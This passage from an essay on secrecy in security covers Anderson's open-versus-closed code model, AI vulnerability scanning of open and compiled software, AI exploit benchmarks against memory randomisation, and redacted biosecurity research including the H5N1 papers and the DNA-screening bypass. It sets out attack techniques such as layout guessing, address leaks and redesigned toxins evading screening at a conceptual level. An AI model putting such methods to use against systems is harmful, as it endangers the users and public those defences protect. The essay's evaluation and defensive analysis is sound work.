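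Suppose a program has many bugs, and a random test has a small probability pᵢ of triggering bug i. Somebody removes each bug as soon as a test finds it. After t tests, bug i is still there with probability exp(−pᵢt), and the chance that the next test fails is

E(t) ≈ Σ pᵢ exp(−pᵢt) ≈ K/t

(The sum in Anderson's main text lacks the first pᵢ, but the appendix to a later chapter includes it.) The last step holds only for large programs after a lot of testing. By then, testers have found nearly all the bugs that show up much more often than once in t tests, and much rarer bugs hardly ever appear, so most failures come from bugs that show up about once in t tests. Under the model's assumptions, the number of these stays roughly constant as t grows. K reflects that number and depends on how good the code was at the start.

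Now suppose that bugs are λ times harder to find without the source code. If only attackers lack it, their chance of finding a bug on each try falls to K/(λt). If the testers lacked it too, their t tests were equivalent to only t/λ tests with the source, so someone who could read the code would find the remaining bugs at a rate of λK/t. The attacker can't read it and finds them λ times more slowly, which brings the rate back to K/t.

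The table applies this to a hypothetical program that has had 10,000 hours of testing, with K = 1 and λ = 4. Anderson later cited an estimate that λ lies between 3 and 5 for mature systems.

| Average hours for an attacker to find a flaw | Attackers have the source | Attackers lack the source |
|---|---|---|
| **Testers had the source** | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| **Testers lacked the source** | 2,500 | 10,000 |

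A company that closes its code hopes for the 40,000 hours. Anderson doubted that a vendor could keep this advantage, because outsiders do most of the testing. A few dozen employees may work on the source for a year, but tens of thousands of people then try the finished program without it, and their combined effort soon outweighs the employees' even if λ is 100.

Closing code that has been open for years gives defenders an initial advantage, because past testers had the source. If the company in the example closes its code and no copies survive, an attacker immediately needs 40,000 hours instead of 10,000. But if closing also ended all further testing, an identical program that stayed open would be just as hard to attack after another 30,000 hours of testing. In the model, the advantage of closing therefore shrinks as testers leave.

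### Where the symmetry breaks

The result assumes that bugs are numerous and independent, that people find them at random, and that somebody fixes them at once. In a later chapter, *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, Anderson compared it to the economic theorem that all well-behaved auctions raise the same revenue. Real auctions raise very different amounts, and the theorem helps economists work out why.

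Some of Anderson's exceptions favour closed code. When a researcher publishes a new type of attack, an attacker may find it easy to check whether Linux is vulnerable by reading the source, but has to build tests to check Windows. Experienced testers also know that most bugs are in recently added code, which attackers can identify from the source.

Other exceptions favour open code. Anderson's team had long seen security vendors keep quiet about flaws until publicity forced them to ship a fix. The processors that protect cash machine PINs had existed for about 20 years, and few people outside the payment industry had looked at them. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective.

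A third kind of exception favours attackers whether or not the code is open. If a program has a million bugs and each takes a billion hours to find on average, an attacker will find one in about 1,000 hours. A defender who spends a million hours has only a 0.1% chance of finding that particular bug first.

Attackers and defenders may also differ in how much they gain from reading the code. If losing the source slows attackers by a factor of λA and testers by λD, closing the code from the start multiplies the attackers' time by λA/λD. For example, if attackers using AI work 12 times faster with the source and volunteers reading it by eye work 4 times faster, closing the code would triple the attackers' time. If the defenders have the AI and the attackers don't, it would cut that time to a third. The effect therefore depends more on which side uses AI more than on whether AI reads code well.

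Attackers can certainly use source code. *Hardening JavaScript Programs against LLM-Based Vulnerability Detection* (2026) cites a test in which a coding agent running GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, reproduced 84.5% of a set of known flaws from source code. Reproducing a known flaw is easier than finding a new one, but the result shows that an attacker no longer needs the strongest American models to work with source code.

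AI also makes two of the model's assumptions less realistic. The first is that people search for bugs at random. People who use the same AI models don't, and they may find the same flaws, as perhaps happened with PHP2Shell. A defender who scans first may then remove much of what an attacker would have found, which would ease the million-bug problem. But Pumfleet's complaint that every scanner finds something different suggests less overlap. The second assumption, that somebody fixes each bug at once, looks even less realistic now that models produce reports faster than people can check them.

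Machine testing also undermines Anderson's reason for discounting a vendor's own staff. A company no longer needs thousands of outside testers if it can buy equivalent machine testing and run it on its private source. A company that closes its code gets this benefit only if it then audits the code heavily. Otherwise it gets only the head start.

That head start also shrinks as attackers speed up, because λ multiplies the time they need to find a flaw in open code. At λ = 4, hiding the source adds six weeks if that time is two weeks, but only three hours if an AI needs one hour.

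### Finding flaws without the source

Schneier's April 2026 essay *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* lists several unknowns, the first being how well AI will work on closed commercial programs. Schneier expected open-source software to be targeted most, but thought AI would soon find flaws from just a copy of a shipped product.

A month later, *Agentic Vulnerability Reasoning on COTS Binaries* (Lee, Kim and Zhang, 2026) provided good evidence for this. It describes Slyp, an agent that reads reconstructed code and tests suspected vulnerabilities on a running copy of Windows. The paper compares Slyp with general coding agents on 20 Windows components containing 64 vulnerable functions.

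| Tool | Vulnerable functions found, of 64 | Cases confirmed with a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Slyp | 64 | 67.5% |
| Codex (OpenAI), default setup | 61 | none |
| Claude Code (Anthropic), default setup | 49 | none |
| Best conventional analyser | at most 35 | not applicable |

The general agents also confirmed flaws well once the researchers gave them Slyp's tools, so much of the difference came from the tools. Slyp has found 39 previously unknown flaws in Windows, eight of them in kernel drivers, for which Microsoft paid $203,000 in rewards. The models in Anthropic's Windows experiment started from a patch that pointed to the flaw. Slyp worked without a patch, but it searched for a type of flaw chosen in advance, which an attacker can also do.

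*Veritas* (Zheng, Jana and colleagues, 2026) looks for flaws in programs stripped of the names that programmers give to functions and data. One kind of code reconstructed from such a program is readable but blurs the size and identity of each piece of memory, while another preserves these but is too cluttered for a model to follow. Veritas first traces how outside data flows through the program, then has a language model check only those routes, using both reconstructions. It found 90% of the flaws in a test set limited to one type of flaw, and a new flaw in software from Apple's ecosystem.

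Zheng and colleagues also describe a flaw that Claude Code missed even though it had the full source code. The agent treated two quantities as equal, but the program multiplied one of them by eight. Veritas found the flaw without the source. This is a single case, which they chose to illustrate their method, but the agent's failure came from careless reasoning, not lack of access to the source.

Neither study ran the same system on the same programs with and without source, so neither gives a value for λ. Both also cover only software that attackers can get a copy of. Attackers can get copies of Windows and of Android fixes whose source Google holds back, but not of the program behind Cal.com's commercial service, which runs on the company's servers. They have to send it requests and study the responses. Attackers can analyse running systems too, as Eden and FSFE argue in *NHS England should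 not hide public code behind closed doors* (2026), but there is little evidence on how much the missing code slows a current model. The GPT-4 agent of 2024, tested mostly on websites, rarely succeeded without a description of the flaw, but that model is out of date.

The British guidance says that seeing the source "modestly" reduces attackers' uncertainty, and that AI may increase this advantage. It attributes this to user research and gives no figures.

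### What AI audits found in open code

Defenders have also been scanning public code. *UK Government Finds 400+ Vulnerabilities in AI Hackathons* (Muncaster, 2026) describes a project in which teams from nine British government organisations spent a month running AI models over their public repositories. The government's case study, *When AI Leaves the Lab*, lists 407 findings, which cost £13,000 in model use, or about £32 each, excluding staff time. Some were already known and covered by other protections. The teams fixed every critical weakness and found no sign that anyone had exploited any of the 407.

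Openness made this easier because the code had gone through checks before publication, so the teams could send it to AI companies with little further review. They also found that many models scan code about equally well if people organise the work carefully. The next phase will include closed code, so the government could eventually compare open and closed code.

One of the worst findings was a flaw in a public repository's automated process that let an outsider run code on the build machine by posting a comment. Making the repository private would have blocked that route, since outsiders could no longer comment. Closing the code for a week while fixing this kind of flaw would be a reasonable precaution.

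Less flattering results came in November. Kobie (2026) reported in *Researchers ‘god-tier’ flaws and leaked credentials in UK government’s open source codebases* that Chris Nesbitt-Smith of the security firm ControlPlane had used Claude to scan 349 codebases from 33 public bodies and found problems in two-thirds of them. *Researcher Finds 100-Plus Flaws in UK Government Code* (Lojo, 2026) put the number of serious flaws at more than 100. The Planning Inspectorate, which handles planning appeals, had left a working login credential in public code for 18 months, giving access to all of its shared document sites.

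Independent projects get similar help. *Claude Finds 493 Security Issues in Open-Source Code* (Ticong, 2026) describes a scan of 25 projects that led to fixes in OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to remote machines. Anthropic now offers free scans to eligible open-source projects, according to *Anthropic Launches Free AI Security Scans for Open Source* (Abdullahi, 2026). Only projects that ask for the reports receive them, and no person reviews the reports before they go out, according to *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers* (Kovacs, 2026). The projects have to check the results themselves, which could be more work than a project with few volunteers can handle.

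### The case for closing, and against

The best-supported argument for closing is that scanning public code is cheap. An attacker could have run the government's scan for roughly the same £13,000, and would have needed only one good result. Closing the code stops attackers from running the same scan on code written afterwards, which Anderson says contains most of the bugs, and from reading each new fix as a clue. Copies made before the closure lose value to attackers only as the program changes.

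Closing source code plausibly gives an organisation time to clean it up, but no data supports this yet. A team could test the idea by closing its code for a month, auditing it and fixing the problems it finds. NHS England has published no such plan or results, and Cal.com's announcement did not include a plan.

However, it is well documented that old copies of code persist after a repository is closed. Several people archived the NHS code, and a capable attacker could have done so earlier without telling anyone. Closure is particularly weak protection for a leaked password, because the copied password works until somebody changes it, and changing it is effective whether or not the repository is public.

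Nesbitt-Smith's work is also direct evidence that outsiders find serious flaws in public code. Nobody has published how many volunteers were examining NHS code before May or how many flaws they reported, so the size of the loss is unknown. Näder's list includes code for health statistics, where outside readers can catch errors in the figures and an attacker seems to have little to gain.

There is now good evidence that AI can read compiled programs, but this is an argument against closing source code only for software that users can download. For a hosted service, hiding new code probably still slows attackers, though nobody has measured by how much. Anderson wanted studies of programs that had split into open and closed versions. Cal.com and Cal.diy are now such a pair, but their login and data code differ so much that a comparison would be rough.

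The British guidance compares the difficulty of reopening closed code to a "one-way door". Once a repository is private, teams stop writing for outside readers, and someone has to check everything they added before it can be public again.

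## Making every copy of a program different

Closing source code is meant to hide a design that is the same in every copy of a program, so anyone who learns it can use that knowledge against all of them. Binary diversification leaves the design public but gives each copy, or each run, a different internal layout, so an exploit that depends on one machine's layout fails on the next. All the major operating systems now do a simple version of this, though the more thorough versions have mostly stayed in research. In tests, attacks by AI systems sometimes succeed against the simple version, but far less often than when it is absent.

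### What an attacker has to know

A running program keeps its code and data in memory, where every byte has a numbered address. In the first section's example, a visitor's overlong name spills into neighbouring memory. That memory may hold the address where the program should continue, so an attacker who overwrites it can make the program continue from a different address. But the attacker has to supply that address, and a wrong one usually just crashes the program.

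Attackers used to find these addresses easily by reading them off their own copy of a program, because systems loaded it into the same place on every machine. Shmatikov's lecture slides, *Address Space Layout Randomization*, give the example of the Slammer worm of 2003, which infected 75,000 database servers with exactly the same code. *Large-scale Automated Software Diversity* (Homescu, Jackson and colleagues, 2015) calls this uniformity a software monoculture, which favours attackers because every target looks the same.

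Address space layout randomisation, or ASLR, removes that knowledge. Each time a program starts, the operating system picks random positions for its main blocks of memory. The PaX project released a version for Linux in 2001, and the other major operating systems added it over the next decade. Many kernels also load at a new position each time the machine boots. Mythos Preview's Windows exploits had to overcome this kernel randomisation.

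### The layout as a key

ASLR fits Kerckhoffs's principle well. Anyone can read how Linux does it, and the secret is a random number that the machine generates and replaces at the next restart, so no person has to hold it. *SoK*, a 2014 survey of software diversity by Larsen, Homescu and colleagues, compares this protection to that of cryptography, because in both cases an attack can succeed by luck. The number of possible layouts therefore matters just as the number of possible keys does.

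In 2004 Hovav Shacham and colleagues measured how long the luck takes. They attacked the Apache web server on a 32-bit Linux machine protected by PaX, which had only 16 random bits to work with, or 65,536 possible positions. Apache kept the same layout after each crash, so they never had to repeat a guess and needed about half the positions on average, or 32,768. The attack took 216 seconds on average, which is about 150 guesses a second. Each extra bit doubles the time:

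| Random bits | Average guesses | Time at the 2004 rate |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 32,768 | 216 seconds |
| 20 | 524,288 | 58 minutes |
| 24 | 8.4 million | 15 hours |
| 28 | 134 million | 10 days |
| 32 | 2.1 billion | 164 days |

On 64-bit PCs, Linux normally uses 28 bits for the shared libraries that programs load.

The attackers in 2004 had favorable conditions. They worked over a fast local network against a server that accepted 150 connections at once, and a quirk of Apache's memory meant they did not have to guess another 24 bits. Over the internet, each connection could take about a hundred times as long, which would lengthen the attack from 216 seconds to about six hours. Most administrators would still need longer than that to install a patch.

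Picking a new layout after every crash only doubles the average number of guesses an attacker needs. With 16 bits of randomness, the average rises from 32,768 to 65,536 because the attacker can no longer rule out positions already tried. Adding one bit of randomness has the same effect, while going from 16 bits to 28 multiplies the work by 4,096.

Even 28 bits can be enough here, though modern cipher keys have 128 or more, because attackers can't test their guesses in private. Someone who has intercepted an encrypted message can try billions of keys on their own computers, but each guess at a layout has to go to the victim's machine, and a wrong one crashes something. A four-digit PIN protects a bank card for the same reason. The Linux kernel has only about 500 possible positions on an ordinary PC, but a wrong guess there usually crashes the whole machine.

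This protection depends on somebody noticing the crashes. If a service restarts automatically and nobody reads the logs, an attacker can keep guessing for ten days.

An attacker who doesn't care which machine they break into can also spread guesses across many machines. If they try one guess on each of 100,000 machines, they can expect to break into one or two with 16 random bits. With 28 bits, the chance of breaking into even one is about 1 in 2,700.

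### One leaked address

ASLR moves each block of memory as a whole, so the distances inside a block are the same in every copy. If an attacker sees in their own copy that one function sits 5,000 bytes after another, the address of either one reveals the other. One leaked address can therefore reveal all 28 random bits for that block and spare the attacker the ten days of guessing.

The leak often comes from a second flaw. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* how this works for the Linux kernel. An attacker who can write anywhere in memory doesn't know what they are overwriting, so they also need a flaw that lets them read memory and find the kernel's position. Randomisation therefore often means that an attacker needs two flaws instead of one. Needing the second flaw makes an attack much harder if usable flaws are rare,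 but adds much less difficulty if an AI can find dozens of them.

A layout is also harder to keep secret than a cipher's key. A key can stay in one well-guarded place, but every address a program stores reveals part of its layout, and a large program stores many. Sometimes a system exposes addresses by design, as in a case Mythos Preview found where the Linux kernel deliberately made one of its own addresses available to ordinary programs.

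### Shuffling the code itself

A more thorough approach changes the distances too, so that the attacker's own copy no longer shows where code sits in other copies. A compiler, the tool that turns source code into a runnable program, can reorder functions, choose different instructions that do the same job, or add padding. The diversified updates that Coppens and colleagues proposed for hiding a fix use similar changes.

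Michael Franz, in *E unibus pluram* (2010), proposed that app stores use what he called a multicompiler to make a unique but functionally identical version of a program for each download. He argued that this had become practical because software was now distributed online, compilers had become very reliable, cloud computing could supply the processing power, and computers were fast enough that a small slowdown was acceptable. Larsen, Brunthaler and Franz (2014) made the same case, emphasising online distribution and cloud computing.

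Two systems get much of the benefit without custom downloads by shuffling the program on the user's own computer. Since 2017, OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, has used each startup to reassemble its kernel from its component files in a random order for the next boot, so every machine runs a kernel that probably exists nowhere else. Selfrando, which the Tor Project tried in a hardened test version of its anonymous web browser in 2016, shuffles the browser's functions each time the browser loads.

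Shuffling a program's functions gives a far longer key than ASLR. The functions in a 1,000-function program can be arranged in 1,000! ways, which is about 8,500 bits. But an attacker doesn't need the whole arrangement. Five particular functions can be placed among 1,000 slots in roughly 10¹⁵ ways, so finding them takes about 50 bits. This is still about four million times as many possibilities as ASLR's 28 bits.

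### Reading the layout during the attack

In 2013 Kevin Snow and colleagues showed that this longer key can leak too. Web browsers run programs supplied by the sites they visit, and a program that can exploit a flaw to read memory can do so repeatedly. Memory is divided into pages of 4,096 bytes, so one leaked address shows that the whole page around it is readable, and the code there contains addresses that lead to other pages. The researchers' attack on Internet Explorer mapped the shuffled code this way and adapted to what it found as it ran. Shuffling the code once, however thoroughly, doesn't stop such an attack.

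The following year Andrea Bittau and colleagues attacked servers without having a copy of the program, including one that a colleague had written and kept to himself. The servers restarted with the same layout after every crash, so the attackers could learn a little about that layout from whether each request caused a crash. Their tool took control in fewer than 4,000 requests, or about 20 minutes, on 64-bit Linux with ASLR switched on. This is much faster than guessing the whole layout at once, just as a four-dial combination lock is easier to open if each dial clicks when it is right. Opening the lock then takes about 22 tries on average instead of about 5,000.

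Picking a new layout after every crash adds much more than one bit of security against this attack, because it makes everything the attacker has learned worthless. The change is fairly simple, because the server only has to start afresh instead of copying itself. The attack is also a warning for companies that rely on hiding a hosted program, because attackers can learn from a server's behaviour what its owner never published.

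Snow's attack was harder to defend against. One response, Readactor (2015), uses a processor feature that lets a program run its code but not read it. It also hides the addresses that point to code, and it slowed standard test programs by about 6% on average. Another, Shuffler (2016), keeps moving the code while the program runs. Moving it every 50 milliseconds slowed programs by about 15%. A layout leaked to a distant attacker over the internet would often be out of date before they could use it.

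Shuffler's 50-millisecond deadline applies to running an exploit, not writing it, so an AI system that writes exploits in an hour instead of a month gains nothing against it. The system could still look for attacks that don't depend on the position of the code, such as corrupting a program's data.

### AI systems against randomised targets

Carlini and colleagues predicted in April 2026 that AI would weaken defences that merely make an attack tedious, because a model can work through the tedious steps quickly. They classed kernel randomisation as a hard barrier instead, and expected it to remain important.

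Their own results partly support this. Mythos Preview found Linux kernel flaws that attackers could trigger over a network, but the kernel's layered defences kept it from exploiting any of them, even after several thousand scans. Starting from an ordinary account on the machine, it succeeded nearly a dozen times by combining two, three or four flaws, and in at least one case it used the first flaw to get past randomisation. On FreeBSD, which does not randomise its kernel's position, the model took over a server across the network without needing a leaked memory address. But that flaw also escaped another standard protection, so the missing randomisation was only part of the reason.

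*No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026) draws a similar contrast. Exploiting FreeBSD took little more than the flaw itself, but on a hardened Linux kernel a human expert had to correct the AI agent at critical steps. The mistakes the paper describes were about how Linux allocates memory, though, not where the kernel is located in memory.

When Anthropic published the Mythos Preview results, it found that no public exploit benchmark was hard enough to measure the model properly. Two harder ones followed within weeks. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 898 real flaws in ordinary programs, the Linux kernel and V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. For each flaw, an agent received an input that triggered it and had two hours to turn that input into a working exploit, with the standard protections off. The researchers then reran only the successful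 cases with protections on.

| Model | Ordinary programs | V8 | Linux kernel | Share that still worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 107 → 25 | 38 → 17 | 12 → 3 | 29% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 → 10 | 27 → 3 | 22 → 8 | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 → 2 | 15 → 0 | 1 → 1 | 6% |
| Four other models combined | 30 → 0 | 7 → 0 | 1 → 0 | 0% |

Every column combined randomisation with other protections. The ordinary programs also had a check that detects overwritten memory, V8 had a sandbox that confines damage to the engine, and the kernel closed off some features to ordinary users. The benchmark lets researchers switch on each protection separately, but Wang and colleagues did not report the effect of randomisation alone.

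Even if each exploit has only a 29% chance of surviving the protections, defenders may not be safe for long. An attacker with exploits for eight unrelated flaws would have about a 93% chance that at least one survives, and one is often enough for an attack to succeed.

In *CyberBinGym*, Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave agents compiled programs from before and after a patch, without source code or a description. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 exploited 20 of 100. When they rebuilt those 20 programs with standard protections, including a randomised position for the program itself, the model exploited only two. One of those two exploits relied on addresses that the program revealed in its own error messages. The drop from 20 to two looks larger than it really is, because models often fail to repeat their own successes.

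In another test, without the protections, Wijayadi and colleagues ran the same model three times on each of 20 tasks. It succeeded in seven of the 60 runs, on five different tasks, and never solved a task in all three runs. These results imply that a task solved in one run had about a 29% chance of being solved in another. At that rate, rerunning the 20 successes without the protections would have reproduced about six of them. The protections may therefore have cut the model's successes from about six to two, rather than from 20 to two. The sample is tiny, and the researchers warn that their test doesn't isolate the effect of the protections.

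ExploitGym has the same problem, since Wang and colleagues reran each successful case in the same way. They also never retried the failures. A fair test would try to exploit every flaw several times, both with and without randomisation.

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) recorded how far each model got in exploiting 41 V8 flaws with all of Chrome's usual protections on. Mythos Preview reached the stage that includes leaking addresses on 21 flaws and ran its own code on 18 of them. Among the eight public models, GPT-5.5 reached that stage on two flaws and the others on none. Mythos Preview gained some control inside the engine's sandbox on 35 flaws but didn't reach the address-leaking stage on 14 of them. That stage also requires escaping the sandbox, so the results don't show which protection stopped those 14 attempts.

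*Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests most directly whether the layout stays secret. In nine of its tasks, the model only had to find the Linux kernel's randomised position. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in six when given the patch and a description of the flaw, and in eight when also given a working proof of concept. GPT-5.4 succeeded in one and four, respectively. In ExploitGym, Opus 4.6 built one kernel exploit with the protections off and none with them on, so learning the layout seems to be easier for it than finishing the attack. However, the tasks used flaws that were known to allow a leak, and many flaws don't.

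They set no such task for Windows because they judged that an ordinary program there could already obtain the kernel addresses it needed. A random layout protects a system only if it stays secret from the attacker.

By autumn, public models were building complete exploits against randomised kernels. In *Aftershock*, Shehada and Qian (2026) started from published Linux fixes and had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol attack Android with kernel randomisation and Android's other defences on. Of 152 candidate flaws, the model triggered 38 from an ordinary app and fully exploited 17. The successful exploits took a median of 14.3 hours and $321 each, or $1,692 each including the cost of all the failures. The researchers ran each exploit on ten freshly booted virtual phones, so the kernel's position changed every time, and the median exploit worked on nine.

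Those exploits either didn't need to know the position or found it again on each boot, so restarting a phone would not protect anyone. Shehada and Qian did not repeat the work with randomisation off, so it could account for anything from a few minutes to most of the 14 hours. Either way, Google took far longer to deliver the fixes. In the eight cases Shehada and Qian could measure, a fix reached Pixel phones a median of 181 days after Linux published it.

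The model also adapted each exploit to other kernels, succeeding all 34 times. Moving an exploit to a newer version of the same kernel line cost a median of $11.59, and moving it to a neighbouring line cost $32.51, about a tenth of the original cost. The ordinary variety among phones therefore offers little protection. Deliberate diversification should protect better, because the model had the source code of each new target, whereas an attacker facing a privately shuffled kernel has no copy to study.

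Nobody seems to have published a test of a current model against OpenBSD's reassembled kernel or a browser protected by selfrando. The spring benchmarks are also out of date. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation of AI hacking ability on real software and hardware, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that built the Android exploits. Those challenges don't measure randomisation separately, but a stronger model will probably find more leaks.

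### What it costs

ASLR requires programs to refer to their own code in a way that works at any address. In 2012 the researcher Mathias Payer found that this slowed 32-bit programs by about 10% on average, but the slowdown is much smaller on 64-bit machines. Shuffling functions once at startup also slows programs little, by under 1% on average according to Selfrando's developers. Defenses that answer Snow's attack cause larger slowdowns, such as Shuffler's 15%.

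The larger problems arise because software companies need every copy to be the same. When a program crashes, it can send the vendor a report with the addresses where it failed, and engineers sort thousands of reports by matching addresses. With ASLR, they only have to subtract the random starting position. If every user's copy has its own arrangement, they need to know which arrangement each report came from.

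A vendor could keep every copy, but a million copies of a 100-megabyte program would fill 100 terabytes. It could instead keep the random number, or seed, from which it generated each copy. At 16 bytes each, a million seeds take up 16 megabytes. But a thief who steals that file can undo the diversification for every customer at once. Kerckhoffs saw the same weakness in secret codebooks. OpenBSD and selfrando avoid it by having each machine do its own shuffling.

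Unique copies also get in the way of reproducible builds. Some projects, including Tor Browser, let anyone compile the published source code and check that the result matches the official download byte for byte, which shows that nobody has slipped anything into it. That check fails if every download is different. A vendor could give each user the seed for their own copy to check it with, but few would. Shuffling on the user's machine solves this too, because the download is the same for everyone.

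Updates get bigger too, because one small file no longer works for every customer. If an update changes 5 megabytes of the 100-megabyte program, a million customers with identical copies download 5 terabytes in total. With unique copies, the vendor has to compute a separate update for each customer or send everyone the whole program again, which would total 100 terabytes. Larsen and colleagues listed crash reporting, patching and leaked layouts among the problems that were still unsolved.

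*Rising From the Ashes* (Ciocarlie, Grosse and colleagues, 2026) gives four further reasons why diversification remains rare. The changes have to come faster than attackers can adapt, often within seconds. Few people have the necessary expertise in compilers and operating systems. A scheme designed for one program seldom suits another. And nobody has a good method for deciding what to vary, and how often, without breaking the program or slowing it too much. The paper suggests that AI agents could study a program, generate its variants and schedule the changes.

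They did not test this, and their first reason applies mainly to systems like Shuffler that keep changing while they run. The suggestion could help most with the shortage of expertise, since an agent could adapt a tool like selfrando to programs whose developers have never used one. It would help less with crash reports, verification and update size, which depend on where the shuffling happens rather than who designs it.

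## Redacted research on dangerous viruses and proteins

Every reader of a scientific journal gets the same paper, whereas a software company can give each user a slightly different program. If part of a paper could help somebody cause mass harm, the journal can print it anyway, withhold the whole paper or cut that part. In December 2011 a US advisory board asked two journals to cut the methods from papers on bird flu. The board reversed this advice four months later, and both papers appeared in full. From 2023 a team led by Microsoft kept secret a weakness in the checks meant to stop people from ordering dangerous DNA. It published the finding after suppliers had improved the checks, and it still restricts some of the data.

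Both findings belong in the cell of Swire's table for disclosures that help attackers and defenders a lot. In such cases he advises sharing the information only with your own side. That requires a way to decide who is on your side and a way to reach them, and the US government had neither in 2011.

### The bird flu papers

H5N1 is a bird flu that rarely infects people and does not spread easily between them, but by 2011 it had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it. That year two groups altered the virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for humans in flu research. Until then, nobody had known whether H5N1 could adapt to spread among mammals. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam sent his group's paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison sent his to *Nature*.

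The US government had funded both studies, and it asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an independent committee, to review the drafts. The board voted unanimously against full publication. According to NIH's *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011), issued on 20 December, the board wanted the journals to print the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. It also asked the researchers to explain the public health purpose and the safety precautions more fully.

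The board could only make recommendations because it had no legal power over publication, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*. Fouchier's team disagreed with its recommendation but sent *Science* a revised version, CIDRAP News reported at the time in *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies*.

Fouchier had already described the work at a conference in Malta in September and then to journalists, according to a statement by the editor of *Science* in Bionity's *U.S. National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) recommends Science to publish*. He had called the result "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", a remark quoted in *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*. The board wanted the main result published as a warning, but the details withheld.

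### No way to share the details

Some people needed those details. Laboratories that monitor flu in birds, for example, might want to know which changes to look for. The NIH therefore said in its statement that the government was working on a secure way to give the information to people with a legitimate need, and the board's chair said that the aim was never to keep it from them.

In February 2012 the World Health Organization (WHO) gathered 22 experts in Geneva, including Fouchier and Kawaoka. The Poultry Site's *Consensus Reached over H5N1 Research at WHO Meeting* (2012) reports that they discussed publishing redacted versions of the H5N1 papers and giving the rest to legitimate recipients, but recognised that such a system would be hard to create quickly. Somebody would have had to decide who qualified, in every country with a flu laboratory, and what would happen to a recipient who passed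 the details on. The experts concluded that publishing the whole papers later would do more for public health than rushing out parts of them, according to UN News' *Experts decide to delay publication of flu virus research after UN-organized talks* (2012). Before publication, they wanted a plan for explaining the studies to the public and a review of laboratory safety.

The WHO also had a diplomatic reason to worry. The National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013) lists a statement from 30 December 2011 in which the WHO warned that the research could undermine its Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, under which countries share flu viruses and benefits such as vaccines. A country that supplies samples might reasonably resent American officials deciding who may read the results.

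Flu researchers had agreed in January to stop this kind of experiment for 60 days. The Geneva meeting extended the pause, as CIDRAP News' *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication* (2012) reported.

### The board reverses itself

The board met again on 29 and 30 March 2012 to consider revised versions of both papers. It spoke to the researchers, saw unpublished epidemiological data, and received a classified security briefing. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's paper in full. The members voted 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper, after some scientific clarifications.

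The majority thought the revised papers would not let anyone cause harm in the near term, and that the data could improve surveillance and help governments choose vaccine strains. It also thought secrecy might lead other countries to see the United States as withholding health information and to stop cooperating.

The six dissenters concluded that the same Fouchier manuscript would enable misuse in the near term. They doubted that the data would help surveillance soon, because existing systems could not detect a highly transmissible flu virus before it spread. In a letter to the NIH dated 12 April, board member Michael Osterholm, a flu epidemiologist at the University of Minnesota who had voted to publish only one of the papers, criticised how the board had reached its decision, according to The Scientist's *Flu Review Criticized*.

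Both groups were judging how easily a stranger could misuse a text, and neither could test its answer. The reversal is therefore weak evidence that the first recommendation was wrong, especially since the researchers had changed the papers and the board had new information. A third of the members still weren't persuaded about Fouchier's paper.

The government accepted the majority's view in April. Collins (2012) added in *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review* that the Dutch government was reviewing Fouchier's work under its own laws. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's on 22 June, nearly seven months after the board's written request.

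Redaction caused a shorter delay than that. *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity* gives March 2012 as the planned date for the redacted versions, so one full paper came out about two months later than its redacted version would have, and the other about three. Nobody finished a vaccine or a better surveillance network in that time, since either would have taken far longer. The government did issue a new policy for overseeing such research, and laboratories had time to discuss safety. Those steps could affect later experiments, but they did not protect people from misuse of these two papers.

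The majority and the dissenters agreed that the government urgently needed a controlled way to share sensitive findings. The board expected more such findings in the "very near future".

### A flaw in the checks on DNA orders

In autumn 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, was preparing a case study for a workshop on AI and biosecurity. He wanted to know whether openly available AI tools could redesign a dangerous protein so that DNA suppliers' screening software would not recognize it. Scientists usually order the genes they need from these suppliers, which check the customer and compare the order with sequences known to be dangerous before making the DNA.

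Horvitz and his colleague Bruce Wittmann used a computer to generate thousands of altered versions of a well-known toxin. They aimed to change its sequence while preserving its shape, and so perhaps its effect. Two DNA suppliers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, ran the designs through their screening software, which missed them. The team called the project Paraphrase because the designs were like sentences reworded to keep their meaning (Microsoft Research podcast, 2025).

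At the workshop, a biosecurity official from the US National Security Council advised the researchers not to distribute the draft paper, according to The Tech (2025). A White House adviser called the finding the first zero-day for AI and biosecurity. Microsoft Research's *The Paraphrase Project* (2025) acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect, because the team was looking for weaknesses before anyone had used them. But the researchers could still copy the procedure for handling zero-days, and Horvitz asked Microsoft's security staff how they deal with unpatched flaws.

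The team then had to decide whom to tell. Jacob Beal of RTX BBN Technologies, which makes screening software, proposed including anyone who had the tools and skill to repeat the experiment within a few hours. Telling such people adds little risk, and they may be able to help with the fix.

Wittmann recalls that all the major screening platforms had a patch within a week or two. Since a patch for one toxin might not work for others, the team extended the test to 72 proteins. Around July 2024 it notified the other members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry body with more than 40 companies, and directed them to the updated software. The team released a preprint in December 2024 and published the full study in *Science* on 2 October 2025.

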